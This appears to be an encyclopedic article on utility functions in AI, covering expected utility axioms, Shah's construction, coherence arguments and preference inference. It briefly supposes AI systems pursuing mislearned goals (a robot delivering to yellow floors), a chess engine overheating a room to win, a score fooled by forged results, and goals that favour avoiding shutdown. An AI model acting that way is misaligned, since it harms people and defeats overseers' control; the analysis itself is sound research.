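# What utility functions describe in AI systems, and whether greater capability changes them

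## What a utility function is and where it comes from

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a set of preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to model choice, especially under uncertainty, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the idea from them. In AI the term has two readings. On the summary reading, a utility function only describes how a system behaves across situations, as an equation describes the path of a thrown ball. On the target reading, the system itself represents the function and chooses actions to maximise it. Much of the debate over advanced AI concerns whether systems will come to have utility functions, or different ones, as they grow more capable, and an argument that holds on one reading may well fail on the other. The theorem behind the modern concept dates from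 1944, before AI was a field, and by itself it supports only the summary reading.

### From preferences to numbers

In this theory preferences come first and numbers second. Take an agent, here anything that chooses between options, and write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B. If B ≽ A holds as well, the agent is indifferent, A ∼ B. If it does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. Two conditions turn such comparisons into an ordered list:

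- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The comparisons do not run in a circle.

When a finite set of options meets both conditions, one can rank the options from worst to best, with ties where the agent is indifferent, and assign them numbers that rise with rank. The result is an ordinal utility function. Its numbers represent only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of outcomes, where a coin flip decides which outcome in a pair the agent gets. One pair has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and the other has 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which seems to favour the first pair. But raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and changes the averages to 3 and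 5, which seems to favour the second.

To say anything about risky options, then, one needs to know how far apart the outcomes lie. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the distances by asking about lotteries. Let {A, p; C, 1 − p} stand for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern required completeness and transitivity to hold for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes, and they added two axioms:

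- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which B ∼ {A, p; C, 1 − p}. Some mix of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p}. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

The expected utility of a lottery L is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability: EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

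### A worked example

The Stanford entry illustrates the construction with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An interviewer asks what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make a lottery just as good to her as a certain trip to Bangkok. She answers three quarters. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the utility of Bangkok follows:

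u(Bangkok) = ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 0 = 0.75

We can now use these numbers to predict choices she hasn't been asked about. Suppose she can have either a fair coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam or a ticket with a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 60 per cent chance of Amsterdam. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.375 and the ticket has 0.4, so she should take the ticket.

The general proof uses the same reasoning as this prediction. She considers Bangkok as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. By independence, replacing Bangkok with that lottery in the coin flip makes the flip neither better nor worse for her. The flip then gives a 37.5 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 62.5 per cent chance of Amsterdam. (This step also assumes that an agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery to which it reduces.) She is therefore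 choosing between a 37.5 and a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff. With any finite number of outcomes, continuity supplies an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes for each one, and independence permits the substitution. On a scale from 0 to 1, an outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble.

The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, the coin flip at 2.5 and the ticket at 2.6, and she still takes the ticket. Every function that represents her preferences has the form u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive (here a = 4 and b = 1). Mathematicians therefore call u unique up to positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares such scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Every change of scale preserves the ratios between differences, so the step from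 Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

Utility therefore has no absolute level, and one agent's numbers can't be compared with another's. A second traveller might give the interviewer the same answers as the first, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. A utility function also doesn't show how hard an agent strives, because multiplying all the function's values by a thousand gives a description of the same agent.

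### Doubts about the axioms

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Completeness, for example, requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, and it is not obvious that anyone can rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition equate preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic, since an agent who has to choose always chooses something. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view an agent can choose without having compared the options. A language model that has to answer "A" or "B" will usually print one of the letters, but this alone does not establish that it ranks the options.

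Some philosophers object to transitivity because the basis of comparison can shift. A buyer may prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its beauty, which makes the preferences circular. John Broome replies that if the context of comparison really alters an option, the option's description should mention it, which removes the circle. But with fine enough descriptions, no pattern of choice counts as intransitive, so the axiom no longer rules anything out.

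People who would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill are accepting a very small chance of death for $10. Continuity looks wrong to some of them because they think they would never accept such a risk, however small, for that amount.

The best-known trouble concerns independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which a random draw selects:

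| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is safe, and L3 to L4 because they will probably get nothing from either. No utility function allows both preferences. L1 and L2 pay the same on the last 66 tickets, so preferring L2 means that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0). L3 and L4 also pay the same on those tickets, and preferring L3 means that the reverse inequality holds. Preferences of the Allais kind can satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, so these three conditions are not sufficient for the theorem, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) lists them as sufficient.

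Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result covers lotteries with known probabilities, but in most real situations the probabilities are not known. A mountaineer deciding about a summit, for example, has to form her own view of the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases. From preferences that satisfy his axioms, one can derive both a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs and a utility function that represents its desires. The derivation requires a very large set of options, including some that nobody could perform, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. In practice, anyone who wants to infer the utilities of a person or a machine from its behaviour also has to separate desires from beliefs, because the same action can come from an unusual desire or a mistaken belief.

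### What the numbers save and what advice they add

One can understand the theorem as a result about compression. Suppose one wants to record everything an agent would choose among N possible outcomes. Without any axioms, this takes an answer for each pair of outcomes, which is N(N − 1)/2 answers in all, or 4,950 for a hundred outcomes. If the preferences are complete and transitive, a ranking of the hundred outcomes holds the same information. Lotteries add infinitely many choices, since even two outcomes can be mixed in infinitely many proportions. But if the agent obeys all four axioms, a hundred numbers are enough to determine its choice between any two lotteries. Two of those numbers only fix the scale, so only ninety-eight have to be measured, just as the traveller's three holidays needed only one measurement.

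The saving is possible because the axioms rule out most conceivable patterns of choice, but they don't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers. A traveller who ranks Amsterdam first can satisfy them, and so can an agent that cares only about the number of left turns on the way to the airport. Further assumptions, such as that more money is always better, have to be added separately. When nothing is uncertain, continuity and independence impose no constraints, and the theorem shows only that the agent has a ranking.

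The substantive advice in expected utility theory is to obey the axioms, though people often read it as an instruction to work out the utilities and then maximise. That instruction is useless to an agent that already obeys the axioms. Its utility function is built from its own preferences, so whatever it prefers already has the highest expected utility. An agent that breaks the axioms has no such function to maximise. The calculation can still help someone whose preferences are only half formed. If the traveller is sure about her three quarters but has no idea what to think of the coin flip, she can compare 0.375 with 0.4 to see which answer fits the rest of her preferences.

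The Stanford entry on rival theories distinguishes theorists who treat utility as a real quantity, such as strength of desire, from those who treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. Allais held the first view. Many decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century held the second, as do many economists today. If utility is a real quantity, then maximising its expected value is a substantive requirement that an agent could fail to meet. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that the function measures a real quantity.

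The two readings of a utility function in AI differ in the same way. Another encyclopedia article titled *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for judging decisions, not a procedure for making them. In its account, rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) instead describes maximising expected utility as a strategy of assigning values to outcomes and probabilities to the outcomes of each available action, then always picking the action with the highest average value. A system has a utility function on the target reading if it runs this procedure, and on the summary reading if its preferences are coherent, however it makes its decisions.

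### Utility, reward, loss and policy

Writers on AI do not always distinguish utility functions from similar functions in machine learning. Naudé lists reward, loss, value and objective functions as "equivalents" to utility functions in AI systems. One of his examples is a neural network that classifies images. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the expected number of errors, and he treats this as maximising a utility function with the sign reversed. That is a reasonable description of the training algorithm, but it does not imply that the trained network has preferences, and an image classifier probably has none.

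The differences are clearer in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated warehouse. They write a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour during training. It adds 1 whenever a parcel reaches the loading dock and subtracts 0.01 for every second that passes. The reward function expresses, more or less well, what the engineers want.

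The training produces a policy, a rule that determines the robot's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. In practice, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs probabilities for actions such as turning left or lifting. A policy is enough to meet a standard textbook definition of AI, which Naudé quotes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The definition requires only that an agent implement a function from what it has perceived to what it does, and it doesn't mention utility.

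The training algorithm adjusts the network to lower another quantity, the training loss. In a common design, part of the network predicts how much reward the robot will collect, and the loss includes the square of the prediction error. If the prediction is 3 and the robot collects 5, the error adds 4 to the loss. A low loss doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is delivering parcels, because this part of the loss can be close to zero for a robot that delivers nothing, as long as the network correctly predicts this.

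None of these three is the robot's utility function. To find that, if there is one, somebody has to observe what the robot chooses in many situations and check whether the choices fit a single assignment of numbers to outcomes. The result may or may not match the reward function. Suppose that every dock in the simulation had a yellow floor, and that the engineers then move the robot to a building where the only yellow floor is in a storeroom. The dock is 50 seconds away and the storeroom 100. Under the reward function, a trip to the dock is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a trip to the storeroom is worth −1. If the robot still keeps taking parcels to the storeroom, the function that best summarises its choices ranks a parcel on a yellow floor above a parcel at the dock. The reward function plays no part in these choices, and the robot would make the same ones if the engineers had deleted it when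 training ended.

All this concerns the summary reading, not the network's internal workings. A record of its deliveries alone is not enough to tell whether the network contains some representation of yellow floors and compares its possible actions by how well they lead to such floors.

### Four things that could change

When someone claims that greater capability will change the form of a system's utility function, the claim could mean several things. (Capability is how well a system can perform tasks when it is directed at them, as distinct from what it tends to pursue.)

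It could mean that the system's preferences become coherent. A robot that will swap parcel X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X has no utility function over parcels. It is open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. A later version with a fixed ranking does have a utility function, so strictly speaking the system went from having none to having one.

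Preferences can also differ in what they are about: actions (turn left wherever possible), whole histories, or outcomes, such as where the parcels end up. A robot that likes left turns for their own sake can be coherent. If preferences over complete histories are allowed, one can write down a utility function for any policy, so saying that a system maximises some utility function conveys very little without saying what the function is about.

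Two systems with the same preferences can differ in how strongly those preferences govern their behaviour. For example, two robots may both prefer a parcel at the dock to a parcel left in the aisle. One takes the first adequate route and gives up if it is blocked, while the other searches through thousands of plans, including some that begin with moving whatever is in the way. The size of the utility numbers does not measure this difference, since the scale is arbitrary. On an AI Impacts page, Katja Grace distinguishes goal-directedness from coherence. She holds that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, but thinks it likely that systems which become more coherent will generally become more goal-directed too. This second claim is a conjecture about how systems tend to develop, and it needs its own evidence.

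Last, a system could begin to explicitly represent preferences that were previously only implicit in its behavior. A conventional chess program computes a score for each position it considers and picks the move that leads to the best score. A neural network trained to imitate the program's moves might play almost identically without computing any scores. On the summary reading, the two have nearly the same utility function, while on the target reading, only the program has one. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look inside the network or find positions unlike any in its training, where copying the program's habits and searching for the best score would lead to different moves.

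## Utility as a summary of what a system does in every situation

On the summary reading, a utility function has to fit what a system does and nothing more. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that some function always fits, as long as it may refer to the system's own actions. His construction takes a policy that fixes an action a after every history h, and turns it into a utility function:

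U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy gets a U of 1 at every step of a run. That is the most any system could get, so the system maximises the total of U over the run.

### A robot that twitches

Suppose a robot can only twitch its arm left or right, and does so twice before it stops. Its engineer filled in the policy by tossing a coin. The robot twitches left first, then right. The policy also needs an entry for what the robot would do if it had twitched right first, even though that never happens, and the entry is to twitch right again. There are four possible sequences of two twitches.

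| First twitch | Second twitch | U at step one | U at step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| left | right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot twitches left and then right, which scores 2 in total, and every other course of action scores less. The coin could have produced any of eight policies, since there are two possible actions for each of three histories. Each policy maximises its own version of U, even though nothing inside the robot calculates U.

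Chance events in the robot's surroundings don't change its score. If a lamp flickers at random between the twitches, the policy has one entry for "lamp on" and another for "lamp off", and the robot scores 1 either way.

The simple formula fails when an action can end the run early. Suppose runs last at most ten steps, and a second robot's policy is to switch itself off at once, but to twitch left after any history in which it hasn't. The robot gets a total utility of 1 if it follows the policy, but 9 if it deviates at the first step and then twitches left nine times. We can fix this by giving 1 only while every action so far has matched the policy. The robot then gets no utility after a deviation, so switching off at once is its best option.

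In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used a reward function of this kind for another purpose, to show that some reward function would produce safe behaviour if such behaviour is possible at all. Their function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, the set of histories in which it behaves safely. Every optimal policy then stays inside H. The proof also works if H contains only the history of a twitching robot. Leike and colleagues add that the existence of such a function does not settle whether anyone could learn it from a realistic amount of data.

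### What follows from the construction

The claim that a system maximises some utility function excludes no behaviour. It is true of the twitching robot and, if we define "action" loosely enough, of a thermostat or a rock. Shah was replying to the argument, roughly, that a very capable AI system will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, that such maximisers are dangerous, and that the system will therefore be dangerous. The first premise may be true, but it is also true of the twitching robot, which is harmless. Any danger must come from which function the system maximises, and the premise does not specify that.

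The same goes for the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and somebody mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe. The function is now slightly wrong, but the worst that the mistake can cause is a stubbed toe. Shah thinks the worry makes sense for functions that get some broad concept wrong, such as what people care about in their lives, and that these are a small and unusual part of all possible utility functions.

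Some utility functions are still more plausible descriptions of a system than others. Shah's function has an entry for every entry in the policy, so it lacks the brevity that makes an ordinary utility function useful. It also makes no predictions, since finding its value for a new history requires first finding out what the system does there. By contrast, "It ranks parcels on yellow floors highest" is a short description of the delivery robot that learned to take parcels to yellow floors. It implies that the robot will head for the yellow floor in a building where nobody has tested it, and this prediction could turn out to be false. Statistical measures of goal-directedness use this difference by comparing how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well rival accounts do.

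Physics also limits how arbitrary a policy can be. A robot with two possible twitches and n steps has 2ⁿ − 1 histories at which it must act, which is 3 for two steps and 1,023 for ten. For 300 steps it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store an arbitrary table of that length. Any policy that a real system follows for long must therefore have a shorter description, such as a program.

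A shorter description of a system's behavior need not be a goal. "Connect the motors to a random number generator" is very short, and it describes a robot that twitches at random. Limits on memory rule out most conceivable policies, but some of those that remain pursue no goal.

### Policies that involve chance

That last robot raises a difficulty, because Shah's formula assumes that the policy picks one definite action after each history. Suppose that a robot twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If p is the probability of left, the expected utility of a twitch is

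p · u(left) + (1 − p) · u(right).

This is a straight line in p. If u(left) is larger, the best choice is p = 1, and if u(right) is larger, it is p = 0. The robot's 70–30 mixture is optimal only if the two utilities are equal, in which case every other mixture is optimal too. If we set U to 1 for both twitches, the robot does maximise U. But it is then indifferent between left and right, and U doesn't explain why it goes left more than twice as often as right.

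A utility function can single out the 70–30 mixture only if we change the objective or the description of the system. We could count the robot's random draw as part of its history. If the robot draws a number from 1 to 10 and goes left on 1 to 7, the draw determines its action, and Shah's formula applies again. Or we could make utility depend on p, the probability of going left, for example through −(p − 0.7)², which is highest at p = 0.7. This abandons expected utility theory, because utility is no longer assigned to outcomes.

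The third option is to treat the robot as a noisy chooser with fixed utilities rather than as a maximiser. In the common version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this noisy rationality in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Under this model, a 70–30 split corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is a real hypothesis about behaviour, because it implies particular frequencies in other choices. It differs from maximisation, since a maximiser with the same utilities would go left every time. The difference matters for language models, which ordinarily draw their words from a probability distribution.

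### Snapshots and histories

The construction works because U can depend on everything the system has done. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies to any set of outcomes. If outcomes are limited to snapshots of the world at one moment, the construction no longer works for many behaviours.

Suppose the twitching robot's arm starts in the centre and each twitch moves it one notch. Twitching left then right returns the arm to the centre, and so does right then left, so a utility function that depends only on the arm's final position can't rank one sequence above the other. Now suppose each twitch uses some battery charge and the robot puts at least a little value on charge. It could keep still instead, which would leave the arm in the centre with more charge. A utility function over final snapshots therefore can't make the two twitches optimal if it values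 charge, but Shah's function over histories still does.

Richard Ngo examined both choices of domain in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Her behaviour is incoherent if outcomes are snapshots and she values money, because she could have stayed where she was and kept the $150. But if outcomes are whole histories of the world, she may just like histories in which she travels in a circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument Ngo was assessing, had used this kind of circular travel as a standard case of incoherence, so he presumably did not have whole histories in mind.

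A utility function over snapshots excludes some goals that seem sensible. Ngo imagines an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment can't settle whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note in the false belief that he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly care about how things come about as well as how they end up. So a system with preferences over histories isn't necessarily strange or aimless, and no theorem requires an intelligent system to care only about snapshots.

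Another problem with snapshots is that the world never returns to exactly the same state. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is slightly older and has new memories. Strictly speaking, she has paid $150 to move from one snapshot to a different one, which is no more incoherent than paying for a holiday. People ignore such differences in everyday life. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though the second offer would leave them with both an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. However, the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television screen.

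Ngo concludes that the claim "highly optimised agents look coherent" is meaningful only if one groups outcomes by the features people find important, leaves out features that extend over time, and judges coherence by what remains. He thinks the mathematical arguments do not support the claim in that form, and that it would be more honest to speak of goal-directedness and admit that the term is partly subjective. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the overall argument.

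His conclusion may be a little too strong. One proposed repair is to treat histories as the same outcome if the processes that shape AI systems, such as training, do not distinguish between them. If all sequences of twitches are then the same outcome, no utility function over outcomes can favour the robot's own sequence. The robot can still count as a maximiser by being indifferent between outcomes, so the repair matters mainly when twitching wastes something those processes reward, such as charge or money. The content of the claim then comes from facts about training, which have to be discovered.

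The domain also affects what most utility functions favour. Suppose a program controls a box with a coloured lamp. At the first step it either leaves the power on or cuts it permanently, and at each of the next two steps it sends the command "red" or "green". The lamp can show four different sequences with the power on, but it stays dark whatever the program sends if the power is cut. If utilities are assigned at random to these five outcomes, the chance that darkness has the highest utility is one in five. With ten later steps instead of two, it is one in 1,025. But if utilities are assigned to complete histories, including the commands, there are as many histories with the power cut as with it on, so the chance that the best history has the power cut is one half, however many steps there are. The argument that most goals give a system a reason to stay switched on therefore depends on an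 assumption about what the utilities are assigned to.

### When two outcomes count as the same

Philosophers encountered this problem before AI researchers did. Broome includes the alternative in the description of each option. The car buyer's three options then become six, such as "A when B was the alternative", and the buyer's preferences no longer form a circle.

James Dreier calls this fine individuation, and he concludes that it prevents any pattern of actual choices from establishing that someone's preferences are intransitive. Suppose somebody chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. To infer that her preferences are intransitive, an observer has to assume that Monday's Y was the same thing as Tuesday's. But the two were available at different times and alongside different alternatives, and she might care about that. Shah's construction takes fine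 individuation to its limit by giving a separate description to every action after every history.

Both philosophers prevent this by appealing to something besides choice. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, which rules out caring about Tuesday as such. Dreier, roughly, would ask the person whether she had been treating the two Ys as different. If she had not, her preferences really are inconsistent.

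Neither remedy is easy to apply to a machine. It is unclear which differences it would be rational for a warehouse robot to care about unless one already knows what the robot is for. A language model can answer Dreier's question, but its answer is just more behaviour, and the model might answer differently tomorrow. In practice, an experimenter who reports that a model's preferences are intransitive has decided in advance that certain differences, such as the order of the options on the page, do not count. That decision is usually sensible, but it comes from the experimenter rather than the data.

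### Behaviour in situations that never arise

Some critics of Shah object that his construction unfairly relies on having seen each choice only once. That is often unavoidable with people, but a researcher can copy a program, restore every copy to the same state, and give the copies different options. If one copy picks X over Y, another Y over Z, and a third Z over X, the cycle can't be explained by a difference in timing or a change of mind. The critics say that "it maximises expected utility" can be false once we specify what a system would do in situations that never arise.

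They add that the relevant resources are often obvious. For example, a bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, and we can ask whether it gets as much food as it could for that energy. It may not, and we would learn from the answer about the bacterium and the selection pressures that produced it.

Shah accepts most of this, including that the claim isn't vacuous when the counterfactual behaviour is known, and that it is often easy to say what counts as a resource for a particular system. But he replies that the argument he was criticising isn't about a particular system. It assumes only that some future AI will be intelligent, and is supposed to show that the AI will be dangerous. Nobody can run copies of a system that doesn't exist, or work out what those copies would choose just from knowing that the system will be intelligent.

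The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even the experiment with copies has to assume that X offered with Y is the same outcome as X offered with Z, because the offer is part of each copy's history and Shah's U can refer to it. Given that assumption, researchers can test a particular system for coherence, as the critics say. But Shah is right that the assumption and the test results are extra premises, which an argument from intelligence alone does not have. He has never denied that such premises might be available. He thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, for reasons to do with people and with training methods. Whether training supplies the missing premise was still in dispute in 2026.

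### Aims and mistakes

Even if we settle the domain and know exactly what a system would do in every situation, we cannot infer its aims from its behaviour, because a system can have an aim and be bad at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result of this kind about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In their paper, unlike in training, a reward function represents what the agent wants. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which converts a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and errors. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

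Every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any R at all, one can choose the planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives. The proof takes one line, and it assumes that the observer already has perfect knowledge of the policy and of the environment, so further observation can't help. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
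| 0 for everything | follows π whatever the reward |
| 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The reward function in the middle row is essentially Shah's U. The agents in the other two rows behave the same way, but the one in the top row has no preferences and the one in the bottom row always does what it prefers least.

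A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and find that it doesn't help. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function to obtain it. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. None of these can therefore be much longer than the simplest pair that exists. (The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.)

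A realistic account of a human being, by contrast, must specify the strength of each bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The two authors therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that such an account is longer than the degenerate pairs. Simplicity also fails to distinguish an agent's aims from their opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimise instead of maximise adds almost nothing to the program's length.

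Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, and of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob might hold, only the two remaining tens would beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and be going by the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

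Even if Alice could see Bob's cards, and called when his hand was weaker and folded when it was stronger, her choices would not settle whether she wants the money. They would also fit an Alice who wants Bob to win and gets it wrong every time. Most people would say she wants the money, and they would probably be right. They dismiss the other explanation because they assume that people are reasonably competent at simple tasks, and that assumption doesn't come from watching Alice play. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this type normative. People share enough of them to agree, much of the time, about what other people want.

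The assumption of competence is less secure for a machine, and it affects what to expect from greater capability. The delivery robot that takes parcels to the storeroom may be pursuing yellow floors, or it may be trying to reach the loading dock but able to recognise one only by a yellow floor. Its record of deliveries fits both explanations. A version with better perception will start delivering to the dock if the fault lies in recognition, but will reach the storeroom faster if yellow floors are the aim.

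One can try to decide such cases by looking inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The code seems to make it obvious which Alice wants money. But this depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest, and the numbers inside a neural network have no names.

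## Utility as a target that a system represents and maximises

Some programs contain a utility function that a programmer wrote. A car's route planner, for example, stores a map, predicts how long each route will take and picks the one with the best score. Such a program literally represents and maximises its utility function, and an engineer can point to the few lines of code that define it.

### A route planner at work

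When a driver asks for the way to the station, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It reads the car's position and the latest traffic reports.
2. It lists the routes it could recommend. Here there are three.
3. It predicts what would happen on each route, with probabilities where the traffic is uncertain.
4. It scores each possible result. The score is minus the number of minutes, so a faster trip scores higher.
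5. It averages the scores for each route, weighted by probability, and recommends the route with the highest average.
6. When the car has moved or a new report arrives, it starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula:

best route = argmax over a in A of Σₛ P(s | h, a) · U(s)

A is the list of routes and h is the history of positions and reports so far. P(s | h, a) is the predicted probability of result s if the driver takes route a, and U(s) is the score of that result. "Argmax" returns the route with the largest sum.

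| Route | Predicted travel time | Average score | Chance of arriving within 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 22 minutes (probability 0.7) or 50 minutes (0.3) | −30.4 | 0.7 |
| Ring road | 28 minutes | −28 | 0 |
| Town centre | 25 minutes (0.5) or 35 minutes (0.5) | −30 | 0.5 |

The planner recommends the ring road. Ten minutes later there should be 18 minutes left, but a lorry has shed its load and the predicted time left rises to 40. A side street through the town would take 26 minutes, so the planner recommends turning off.

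If the driver has a train to catch in 25 minutes, an engineer could replace the score before the trip with one that is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late. The map and the predictions would stay the same, but the planner would now recommend the motorway, which has the highest number in the last column. Because the program stores its goal separately from its knowledge, the engineer can change its behaviour by changing only the goal.

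### The target is inside the model

The formula uses the planner's own list of options, its own model and its own scores. If the council closed a bridge last night and the map still shows it as open, the planner will send the driver to the bridge, because it maximises the predicted score. It also won't send false traffic alerts to other drivers to clear the motorway, although that might save ten minutes, because false alerts aren't on its list of options and its model doesn't cover how other drivers would react to them.

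Chess engines are planners of the same kind. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how one of them, Leela Chess Zero, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's policy head suggests moves to explore, and its value head predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if the policy head suggests it strongly or the predicted results are good, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. This only approximates the formula, since the search covers a tiny share of the possible games, but predicted results do guide the choice.

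This search considers only chess positions, so events outside the game, such as a fire in the room, don't affect the engine's choice of move. Switching off the computer would end the game, as checkmate does, but no position in the search represents that event, so the engine doesn't rank it above or below any other outcome.

The engine would need a model that predicts events outside the board, and a score that depends on those events, for its target to concern the wider world. It would also need options other than chess moves to have much influence on them. But its behaviour could become broad even if its score stayed narrow. If the engine could control the heating and its model predicted that overheated opponents make mistakes, it would turn up the heating to win a game, and its score would still depend only on the board. Language models that can run code and send messages already have broad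 knowledge and broad options, so a lot depends on whether anything inside them works as a score, and on what that score refers to.

A program has to compute its score from its own data, even when the score is about the wider world. An engine that counts its wins by reading a results database will score a forged entry as highly as a real win, unless its model distinguishes between the two.

### Thermostats and vacuum cleaners

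A thermostat set to 20 degrees fits the summary reading because it behaves much as if it assigned the utility −|T − 20| to a room at temperature T and chose whether to heat accordingly. But in an old mechanical thermostat, a metal strip just bends as it cools and closes a switch. Nothing in the device predicts what the heating will do or compares heating with not heating.

The difference shows if an electrician mistakenly connects the switch to a cooling unit. In a cold room the strip closes the switch, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. A planner with the same goal and a correct model of the wiring would leave the cooler off. The function −|T − 20| therefore describes the thermostat's behaviour only in houses with normal wiring.

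An early type of robot vacuum cleaner is a less obvious case. It has a dirt sensor in its dust intake and keeps going over a patch while a lot of dirt is coming in. Otherwise it wanders about until its battery runs down or somebody turns it off. Nothing in it registers the state of the whole room, so it carries on even when the room is spotless. "It ranks clean rooms above dirty ones" is a fair summary of its behaviour in most homes, and a clean room is what its designers and owner want, but the robot itself has at most an aim concerning the patch underneath it. A newer machine that maps the flat and plans a path through the unvisited parts does have a target, which is covered floor on its map, so it would mark a room as finished even if its brush had stopped working.

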